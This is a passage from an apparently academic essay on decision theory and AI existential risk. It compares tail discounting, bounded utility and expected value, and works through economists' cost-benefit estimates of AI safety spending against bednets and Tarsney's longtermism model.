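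Under baseline tail discounting, the agent sometimes avoids paying the fee. If she already owns the mixture with Gamble and treats it as her baseline, switching to the mixture with Safe gives her a 1 percent chance of being a million dollars better off and a 1 percent chance of being a dollar worse off. Trimming removes both differences, and the tie-breaker favours Safe. But if she owns nothing and chooses among the same options from scratch, she again pays the fee. Whether she already owns the mixture shouldn't affect what it is rational for her to choose.

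This does little to support expected value. Kosonen points out that people who maximise expected utility with no upper limit on utility are also open to money pumps, because they violate versions of Independence that cover infinitely many possible outcomes. And losing half a cent to a trader is too small a harm to give someone much reason to change their mind about AI.

The preference that he exploits is more worrying than the fee. Suppose a society ranks extinction as the worst possible outcome and uses a threshold of one in 10,000. It is about to run a new AI system that has a one in 5,000 chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system has an even chance of causing extinction, and otherwise brings the same modest benefit as a safe one. A free test would show whether the system is dangerous, and if it were, the society would leave it switched off and lose the benefit. Without the test, the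 chance of extinction is exactly one in 10,000, so the rule trims it away and treats the benefit as certain. With the test, some chance of losing the benefit survives the trimming, so the society prefers to run the system untested. If the society gives at least a one in 10,000 chance to some other future worse than extinction, whether or not it runs the system, the rule trims that future instead. The extinction risk then counts in full, and the society prefers to test. With the same numbers, it would still refuse a free test for whatever outcome it ranks worst.

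## Bounded utility

Bounding utility limits how much any outcome can count and leaves every probability unchanged, including the small ones that discounting ignores. A utility function is bounded if it has a ceiling and a floor or, in Kosonen's notation, if there is a finite M such that |u(x)| < M for every outcome x. An agent with a bounded function still maximises expected utility, so she needs no threshold or partition. She also satisfies Independence, so the trader who exploits tail discounters can't exploit her in the same way.

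### How a ceiling blocks fanaticism

A simple function with a ceiling is

u(N) = 1 − exp(−N/K)

where N is a number of good lives and K is a constant, also measured in lives. The first lives add about 1/K each, and later ones add less and less. K lives have a utility of 0.63, 5K lives have a utility of 0.993, and no number of lives reaches 1. At the rate of the first lives, the whole ceiling is worth K lives, so K can be thought of as the cap.

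With this function, a gamble that pays off with probability ε has an expected utility below ε, however large the prize. A sure good with a utility above ε is therefore always better than the gamble, which rules out fanaticism. If K is 100 billion, for example, saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of about one 100-millionth, so it is better than any gamble whose probability of paying off is lower than that.

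The cap reduces what Pascal should pay the mugger to a small amount. If Pascal gives the story one chance in 10¹⁵, the offer can't be worth more than 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹¹ lives, or a ten-thousandth of a life. Somebody who would pay $4,000 to save a life should therefore pay the mugger up to 40 cents. Kosonen notes that a mugger who kept repeating the offer might still take everything.

Decision theorists have their own reason to bound utility, which comes from Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity implies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. If utility has no upper bound, a St Petersburg game with its prizes in utility has infinite expected utility. Even a tiny chance of playing it is then better than a modest sure good, however terrible the other possible outcome, which violates Continuity. Kosonen accordingly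 calls bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory, but finds it troubling as a view about ethics.

### Capping the difference an act makes

The formula doesn't specify whether N should count the lives that an act saves or creates, or all the good lives in the world, and this choice matters a great deal for AI.

Suppose N counts only the difference an act makes. The donor's $10,000 can save about 2.5 lives through bednets or, on the assumptions used earlier, buy a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If the future is vast, averting a catastrophe is worth nearly the whole cap, K, so the gift to AI safety is worth about 10⁻¹⁰ × K lives. It beats bednets only if K is above 25 billion, about three times the present population. If the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, K would only have to be above 250 million.

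A $1 billion programme has one chance in 100,000 of averting a catastrophe, and the same money would save 250,000 lives through bednets, so the programme is better only if the cap, K, is again above 25 billion lives. Under a cap, unlike a probability threshold, large and small donors get the same recommendation, as long as influence is proportional to money. A society that could remove the whole 0.1 percent risk by stopping AI development should give up at most K/1,000 lives to do so, which is 25 million if K is 25 billion.

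There is no obvious way to choose K, but low values are hard to accept. If K were ten billion, saving everyone now alive would already achieve 55 percent of the most good any act could do.

Capping the difference can also lead to worse prospects overall, as baseline tail discounting did. In the earlier disaster example, the better policy was to save 101 people only if there would otherwise be no survivors. But with a cap of 1,000 lives, that policy is worth 0.96 lives, while saving one extra person whatever happens is worth almost exactly one.

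### Capping the total value of the world

Now suppose N counts all good lives from the present onwards, and K is 100 billion. If AI causes extinction, N is eight billion, the people alive today. If humanity survives, N is 10¹⁴. The risk of extinction is 0.1 percent. (For simplicity, this ignores the years of life that extinction would take from present people.)

1. If humanity survives, one more life adds exp(−1,000)/K. The numerator is a decimal point followed by 434 zeros before the first other digit, so the extra life is worth practically nothing.
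2. If humanity dies out, one more life adds exp(−0.08)/K, or about 0.92/K.
3. Bednets therefore matter almost only in the extinction case. Their expected utility is 2.5 × 0.001 × 0.92/K, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.
4. Averting extinction raises utility from 0.08 to almost 1. The AI safety gift does this with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so its expected utility is about 9.2 × 10⁻¹¹.
5. The gift is therefore about 4,000 times as good as bednets.

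With 10¹⁴ future lives, bounded utility and expected value both give a ratio of 4,000, but only by coincidence. With 10²⁴ lives, the ratio would rise to 40 trillion under expected value and stay at 4,000 under bounded utility. The table shows how many times better the gift is than bednets, with 10¹⁴ future lives.

| K | Cap on the difference made | Cap on total value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 400 |
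| 100 billion | 4 | 4,000 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 40,000 |
| No cap | 4,000 | 4,000 |

When K is one trillion, capping total value makes AI safety ten times more valuable relative to bednets than it is under expected value. The cap lowers the value of averting extinction, but it lowers the value of bednets by a much larger factor.

Lowering the estimated risk doesn't help the sceptic here, because its two effects cancel out. If the risk were one in a million, the donor's chance of averting extinction would be 1,000 times smaller, but so would the chance that the children saved by bednets are among the last people.

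The ratio depends on survival almost certainly leading to a vast future. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity survives AI but soon dies out from something else, having added hardly anyone to the eight billion, the ratio falls from 4,000 to about 36, because bednets matter in that case too.

The ratio also depends on the shape of the utility function. The exponential function flattens out very quickly. With u(N) = N/(N + K), which approaches the same ceiling more slowly, the ratio for a future of 10¹⁴ lives is about 4,300. For a future of only 10¹² lives, the exponential function would give a ratio of about 3,800 and the slower one about 370. So "a few thousand" is a reasonable estimate for a future that far exceeds the cap, but not in general.

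A cap on total value also favours preventing extinction over improving the future in other ways, because futures of 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ lives have almost the same utility. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that such a cap gives no strong grounds for treating every future as either close to the best or close to worthless. It also concludes that this view does not hold up well under moral and empirical uncertainty.

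### The costs of a cap

The donor's utility function ranks AI safety above bednets because it assigns almost no value to saving a child if humanity goes on to flourish. Few AI safety donors would want to defend their choice that way. A society with the same utility function would stop AI development to remove a 0.1 percent risk, even if the technology would otherwise save a billion people now alive, because a billion lives count for very little next to 10¹⁴.

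Beckstead and Thomas describe a related problem, in which bounded utility can recommend chasing remote possibilities even though it was supposed to prevent this. In their example, the historians of Utopia report a long and happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide its horrors. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the records are true and the past contained a trillion good lives, and a 1 percent chance that they are false and it contained only ten billion. If N includes past lives and K is 100 billion, then saving 10,000 people only if the records are false is about twice as good as saving a million people only if they are true.

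The exponential function does avoid a simpler version of this problem. Adding a fixed number of distant or past lives to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so the ranking of options stays the same. Other bounded functions lack this property. But the exponential function is bounded below only if N can't be negative. If miserable lives count as negative, its utility can fall without limit, and anyone who uses it becomes fanatical about preventing misery.

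Adding a floor creates another problem, because a trivial benefit can then outweigh a risk of far more suffering. Kosonen, following Beckstead and Thomas, imagines a choice between two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. Under the first, heads creates many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. Under the second, heads creates far more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the unhappy lives in the first option already bring utility close to the floor, the extra lollipop can make the second option better. By the same reasoning, a society could treat an AI disaster that caused vast suffering as hardly better than one that caused a billion times more.

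A ceiling on utility also makes people timid about saving lives. If K is 100 billion, saving 500 billion people for certain is better than a 99.3 percent chance of saving any larger number.

Kosonen's main objection concerns Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. She shows that a bounded theory violates this principle if it measures how good an outcome is by adding up everyone's well-being, as total utilitarianism does. In a version of her case with the donor's numbers, two treatments could each give Alice an extra happy year. The first works only if humanity is going to survive the century, which has a probability of 99.9 percent, and the second works only if it isn't. The first treatment is better for Alice, and nobody else is affected. But with K at 100 billion and a future of 10¹⁴ lives,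 the cap makes her extra year practically worthless if humanity survives, so the rule ranks the second treatment higher.

The case is contrived, but choosing a different function would not remove the problem. Kosonen's general proof uses a bet that has an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's well-being by a fixed amount and affects no one else.

1. Suppose the bet is at least as good for Alice as refusing it. For the overall ranking to agree with her however well off other people are, each further step up in total well-being must add at least as much utility as the step before. A hundred steps then add at least a hundred times as much as the first, and the function has no ceiling.
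2. Suppose instead that refusing is at least as good for her. The same argument, applied to steps down, shows that the function has no floor.

Any function with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore sometimes disagree with Alice about a choice that affects only her. This fits the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if individual and overall rankings all follow expected utility theory, and the overall ranking respects Pareto, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone has equal weight and there is no limit on how many people there could be, this sum has no ceiling. Utilitarians often cite the theorem in support of their view, so those who cap total value give up one of their best arguments.

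The objection is a good reason to prefer expected value to a cap, at least for people who find Ex Ante Pareto compelling. It doesn't favour probability thresholds over caps, because Kosonen argues elsewhere in her thesis that ignoring small probabilities violates the principle too.

### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

Economists often use bounded utility for a more ordinary reason, which is that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. The cap in his model applies to how much one person can gain from consumption in a year. It does not limit how much additional people or additional years of life can count. He uses the function

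u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where c is a person's annual consumption, ū is a constant, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero. If γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility above ū. If γ is exactly 1, the function becomes ū + log c, which has no ceiling.

In the simpler of his two models, society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g while it runs, and humanity faces a risk δ of extinction each year. Society should maximise e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)), the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption afterwards, where c₀ is consumption today. The best time to stop is when

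v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) · c) = g/δ

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that v is about 6 in the United States, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, and eventually more growth isn't worth the danger. With growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent annual risk, society should stop pursuing that growth when v reaches 10.

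| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ceiling) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below the value of a year of life, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but the table shows how much the decision depends on γ, even when everyone agrees about the risk.

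His second model treats the risk as a single gamble that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Society should adopt AI if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) ÷ (welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

The next table gives this cut-off for growth of 10 percent a year, and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

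| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For infinite consumption with no change in the death rate, the cut-off has a simple formula:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where v is 6, g₀ is ordinary growth of 2 percent, and r is 2 percent, the rate at which the model discounts future welfare once it allows for births and deaths. With γ at 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or about 7 percent. Even unlimited wealth isn't worth more than that, because people who are already fairly rich have little left to gain from consumption. Longer lives are different. They reduce the chance of dying, which is also what makes extinction bad for the people in the model, so the cap on consumption doesn't limit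 their value.

On these figures, a society that faces a 0.1 percent risk should continue developing AI. If the risk is 10 percent and γ is 2 or 3, it should continue only if it expects AI to make people live much longer.

Giving more weight to the future makes the cut-off more extreme. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the cut-off falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because society is risking an almost endless future for a limited gain. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds cut-offs above 90 percent with very little discounting. He illustrates this with a world where the same number of people are born each year. If they live twice as long, the population doubles, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that.

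This result does not justify accepting a 90 percent risk. The model only compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk, which could make waiting the best choice. Waiting is especially attractive to somebody who cares about the far future, because a delay of a few decades matters little compared with everything that follows. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify lower cut-offs.

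### Uncertainty about whether value has a ceiling

Most people who find a cap plausible aren't certain of it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that someone in this position should mostly act as though there were no cap. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that value is bounded, and you can choose one of three deals:

- A gives 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
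- B gives ten billion units if value is unbounded.
- C gives one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of infinite value if value is unbounded.

B seems better than A, since it offers far more value with the same probability. C is better than B if value is unbounded, at least for someone who maximises expected value, and neither yields anything if value is bounded. So C is better than A, and you should accept the sort of long shot that only a fanatic would take. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this argument works even if you give fanaticism only a one in ten billion chance of being true, and that it counts against ignoring small probabilities as well as against capping value.

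Beckstead and Thomas give a more careful version. Suppose every theory you take seriously ranks prospects by expected utility, and so do you. Suppose also that you prefer one option to another whenever all of those theories consider it at least as good and one considers it better. By Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people, your utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

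u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where every weight α is above zero. If any one of these functions has no ceiling, neither does yours. Any confidence at all in an unbounded theory therefore makes you reckless.

For the donor, whose possible payoff is large but finite, the weights still matter. Suppose she thinks the difference an act makes is probably capped at one billion lives. Her AI safety gift is worth a tenth of a life if that is right and 10,000 lives if there is no cap. If the first lives saved count equally on both views, she should prefer AI safety to bednets once she gives the uncapped view more than about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being correct. That threshold is low, but it depends on putting the two views on the same scale.

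Michael O'Connor, commenting on Bentham's Bulldog's post, denies that any such scale exists. He doubts that value can be counted at all, and sees no reason to think that a unit of it would mean the same thing in different theories. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument needs only some clear cases in which a result under one theory matters more than a result under another, not a common unit. But a defender of the cap can refuse to make even those comparisons. She might say that ten billion units under a theory she rejects are neither better nor worse than 50,000 under the theory she accepts.

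The argument also assumes that someone uncertain about which theory is right should maximise expected value across theories, with no cap and no threshold. Someone who rejects fanaticism has little reason to grant this. She could ignore theories she finds sufficiently improbable, or follow what Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman call My Favourite Theory and act on whichever theory she thinks most likely. Beckstead and Thomas mention this second option, and say that one could reasonably take their result as an objection to using expected utility for uncertainty about values.

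Even if the argument succeeds, accepting it is uncomfortable, because the donor would also have to pay Pascal's mugger and, if infinite value is possible, care more about any chance of achieving it than about 10¹⁴ ordinary lives. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this might change little in practice, since a flourishing civilisation is probably best placed to find infinite value if there is any. The donor could then go on giving to AI safety, but her main reason would be a remote chance of infinite value.

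## The value of AI risk reduction for people alive now

A donor may not need infinite value, or even a vast future, to justify giving to AI safety. If AI caused human extinction soon, it would kill about eight billion people alive today. If a decision rule excludes every payoff larger than that, remote chances of enormous futures drop out of the calculation, and a cap on utility hardly changes the value of the payoffs that remain. For instance, with a cap of 100 billion lives on the difference an act makes, saving eight billion people still counts as saving 7.7 billion.

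Counting only people alive now answers critics whose sole objection is the size of the payoff, but it doesn't change the recommendation for a donor whose decision rule ignores her one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe.

### What it costs to save a life

On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a $1 billion programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. In expectation, that saves 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, or one life for every $12,500. Bednets save a life for a little over $4,000, according to the 2020 GiveWell figure that Kosonen uses, so they save about three times as many lives with the same money. The donor's $10,000 would save 0.8 lives through AI safety and 2.5 through bednets.

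A higher estimate of the risk reverses this. The cost of saving a life is

C ÷ (r × f × N)

where C is the money spent, r the risk of catastrophe, f the fraction of that risk that the money removes, and N the number of people who would die. With C at $1 billion and N at eight billion, the results are as follows.

| Risk of catastrophe | $1 billion removes 1% of it | $1 billion removes 0.1% of it | $1 billion removes 0.001% of it |
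|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| 5% | $250 | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $125,000 |

If $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk, AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets once the risk is above about 0.3 percent. At the 5 percent median from the survey of AI researchers, it is 16 times as cost-effective. Kosonen remarks that reducing existential risk might be right for its near-term benefits alone, and on these figures anyone who accepts the survey's estimate should agree.

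r and f affect the cost equally, but we know even less about f. The estimates of AI risk discussed so far run from 0.1 to 10 percent, a factor of 100. Assumptions about what money achieves differ by a factor of about 1,000, as a comparison with the economist Charles Jones's figures will show. Kosonen adopts Greaves and MacAskill's 1 percent figure as "plausible" without adding evidence. Whether f is positive is also open to dispute. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's work, notes that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

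The $12,500 figure also makes AI safety look slightly more cost-effective than it is. The 0.1 percent risk covers a whole century, and many people alive now would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in that period. Those still alive would have fewer years left to lose than the young children whom bednets protect.

### What governments will pay

Governments routinely pay far more than $12,500 to save a life. Economists estimate how much people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, either by asking them or by looking at the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5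 million.

Shulman and Thornley apply these values to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate a 17 percent chance of one over the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they expect it to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

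1. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of at most nine billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

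The benefit exceeds the cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate in official use. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and the benefit to them, $517 billion, is enough to justify the package. Shulman and Thornley think the package is more likely to lower the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

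The weak step in the argument is the claim that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they do not have room for a full defence. They ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit our evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That means removing only about a twentieth of the risk if Ord's estimates are right, but more than half if the true risk is a tenth as large, which is much harder to believe.

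The package could also pass a cost-benefit test while its AI component failed, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. If the risk from AI over the decade is 1 percent, roughly Ord's estimate spread evenly across decades, the spending would need to remove only 0.15 percent of that risk. If the risk is 0.01 percent, Greaves and MacAskill's figure spread the same way, the spending would need to remove about 15 percent of it.

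The package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test at $50,000 per year of healthy life, a value that American health analysts often cite. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 the benefit would be $412 billion, only just above the cost, and at $50,000 it would be about half that. They argue that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that analysts haven't updated it since the mid-1990s. They also believe that many of the individual measures would still pass at that value.

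### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones, whose work on growth and extinction capped the value of consumption, has also estimated how much society should spend on making AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is around 5 percent of GDP a year.

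But $100,000 is what it would be worth to eliminate the risk, and money may not do that. Jones therefore assumes that spending x reduces the risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. Society chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where y is income, V is the value of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β discounts the future. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and strikes after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Future generations count for nothing.

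Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years to reduce AI risk. He also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

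Jones's baseline result is inconsistent with his own inputs. He values a life at about 120 years of consumption after allowing for the ten-year wait, so removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The mismatch seems to arise because the equations express the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in units of ten years' GDP. With both in years, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case is nothing. The simulations use the same equations, so their results are presumably too high as well.

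This does not show that society should spend nothing. With a 5 percent risk and the other inputs unchanged, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety. Jones's assumption about effectiveness is also very pessimistic for small budgets. If a year's GDP of $31 trillion removes a quarter of the risk, $1 billion removes roughly 0.001 percent of it, about a thousandth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume. At that rate, saving one American costs around $34 million. On Jones's curve, the first billion is only slightly more effective than the average billion, but in practice the best projects should achieve far more than the ten-thousandth best. His model is therefore a poor guide to whether a government should spend its first few billion dollars on AI safety.

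Another economic model gives similarly large figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even with risk estimates of around 1 percent, a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But their comparison assumes that this sacrifice guarantees a good outcome. Nobody knows how to guarantee one, so the figure tells us little about the value of any actual programme.

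### Objections to the economists' method

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that the value of a statistical life is a good guide to what societies will pay to prevent extinction. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on asteroid defence to lower the chance of a collision fatal to its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. Perhaps people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or find such small probabilities hard to judge.

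This evidence concerns what governments do, and they may spend too little. It also helps the case for AI safety in one way, because Congress has already paid for a reduction in asteroid risk almost the same size as the one in 100,000 that the AI programme is supposed to achieve. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, the AI programme would save an American life for about $290,000, which passes even Chevalier's lower benchmark. But engineers can test asteroid deflection, as they did in 2022, while no comparable test exists for preventing an AI catastrophe.

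She also points out that a country's spending on risk reduction benefits other countries. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so a government that counts only their lives ignores 96 percent of the people it might save. Other countries may leave the cost to the United States, or take more risks once it has paid. Shulman and Thornley note that countries could instead share the cost. On their cautious assumptions, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth buying if several countries paid for it together.

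Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* questions how effective safety spending would be and whether surveys of AI experts give reliable probabilities. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also doubts that one can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. If a measure slows development, its cost includes the benefits lost by waiting. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also challenges the risk estimates, objecting that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help them.

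The estimates also rely on surveys and wage data that usually concern risks of around one in 10,000. Multiplying the value people place on avoiding such a risk by 100, to get a figure for a 1 percent risk, gives a sum larger than most people's annual income. Jones's model accounts for each further sacrifice hurting more, but its starting value still comes from much smaller risks.

### A good use of money or the best one

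A project can pass a government's cost-benefit test by a wide margin and still be a poor choice for a donor. The table is based on the assumption that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk from AI, and it leaves out discounting.

| Spending | Cost per American life | Cost per life worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 5% risk | about $5,900 | $250 |
| Bednets | Saves no Americans | about $4,000 |
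| AI safety, 0.1% risk | about $290,000 | $12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | about $2.2 million | $80,000 |

Projects that save American lives easily pass a cost-benefit test that values each life at $10 million. But if Shulman and Thornley's package reduces risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it costs about 20 times as much per life saved as bednets do. Their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction lowers the cost to $16,000 per life, which is still about four times as much as bednets. The $10 million figure is the value of a statistical life, which reflects what Americans would pay to protect themselves. The cheapest ways to save a life usually involve helping people in much poorer countries.

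Shulman and Thornley are arguing about government policy, so the domestic comparison matters more here. They think their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental regulations. They also doubt that a democratic government could base its policy on the value of future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices.

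They think relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lose little, because the best measures pass it anyway and later measures reduce risk by less. In their example, there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

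Counting only present people limits how much a society should sacrifice by stopping frontier AI development. Removing a 0.1 percent risk saves eight million lives in expectation, including 340,000 Americans. At $10 million each, the American lives are worth $3.4 trillion, or about 11 percent of one year's GDP. If the society counts all present people equally, it should continue development as long as the technology would save more than eight million of them. Under the cap on total value, saving even a billion would not justify continuing.

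## Whether effects on the far future are likely enough to count

Preventing human extinction from AI has vast value only if humanity then survives for a long time. An estimate such as 10¹⁴ expected lives already includes the probability of such long survival, but some decision rules would ignore that possibility if it were unlikely enough.

### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways to spend $1 million. The money could fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, or it could slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. He assumes that we can't predict particular events beyond that point, only how often something will cancel the effect of the money. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or,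 if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, either by evolving on Earth or by arriving from elsewhere.

If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the effect survives for t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the spending is

EV = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ · n(t)) · e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance that a civilisation exists in a thousand years, vₑ is the value it produces on Earth each year, vₛ is the value it produces each year around each star it settles, and n(t) is the number of stars it has settled by time t. The integral starts a thousand years from now and ends when the last stars burn out, after about 10¹⁴ years. Settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed, so n(t) grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once they leave the Milky Way. The exponential term eventually shrinks faster than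 the cube grows, so the total is finite, and its size depends mostly on r.

Tarsney deliberately chooses values that make the case for reducing extinction risk difficult:

- p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it did nothing else for a thousand years, and that $1 million buys 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ working hours in that period.
- vₑ is six billion years of healthy life per year, roughly what the Earth supports today.
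- vₛ is 300 million years of healthy life per year for each star.
- Settlers set out in a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

The table shows how many times as valuable as public health the spending is.

| Average time before something cancels the effect | If humanity settles space | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
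| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Reducing extinction risk is better than public health if the effect lasts, on average, more than about 7,400 years with space settlement or more than 80 million years without it.

These results depend heavily on p. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million has a one in 100 million chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. If we use their figure and ignore the dangers between the end of this century and the start of his model, the case for AI safety only requires a civilisation that never leaves Earth to last another 167 years on average. So whether that case requires a future in space depends largely on how much one thinks money can achieve now.

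Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than one chance in 1,000. He also thinks it would be overconfident to give less than one chance in 1,000 that r is one in a million per year or lower if humanity does settle space. With both probabilities at these minimums, the spending is at least 47 times as valuable as public health, even with his tiny p. Adding a one in a million chance that settlers surround stars with computers that each run 10²⁵ happy minds raises the ratio to about 158 billion. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of such a future might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

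Nearly all of the 47-fold advantage that makes the case look robust under expected value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, and the money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference. The product of these probabilities is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is 25,000 times lower than even Monton's threshold for ignoring a probability. Tarsney acknowledges that the case may rest on probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, but says more optimistic assumptions could raise this to 10⁻⁸ or more. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure in place of his p, the product is 10⁻¹⁴, which exceeds Monton's threshold but none of the higher ones.

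### The Small Future Argument

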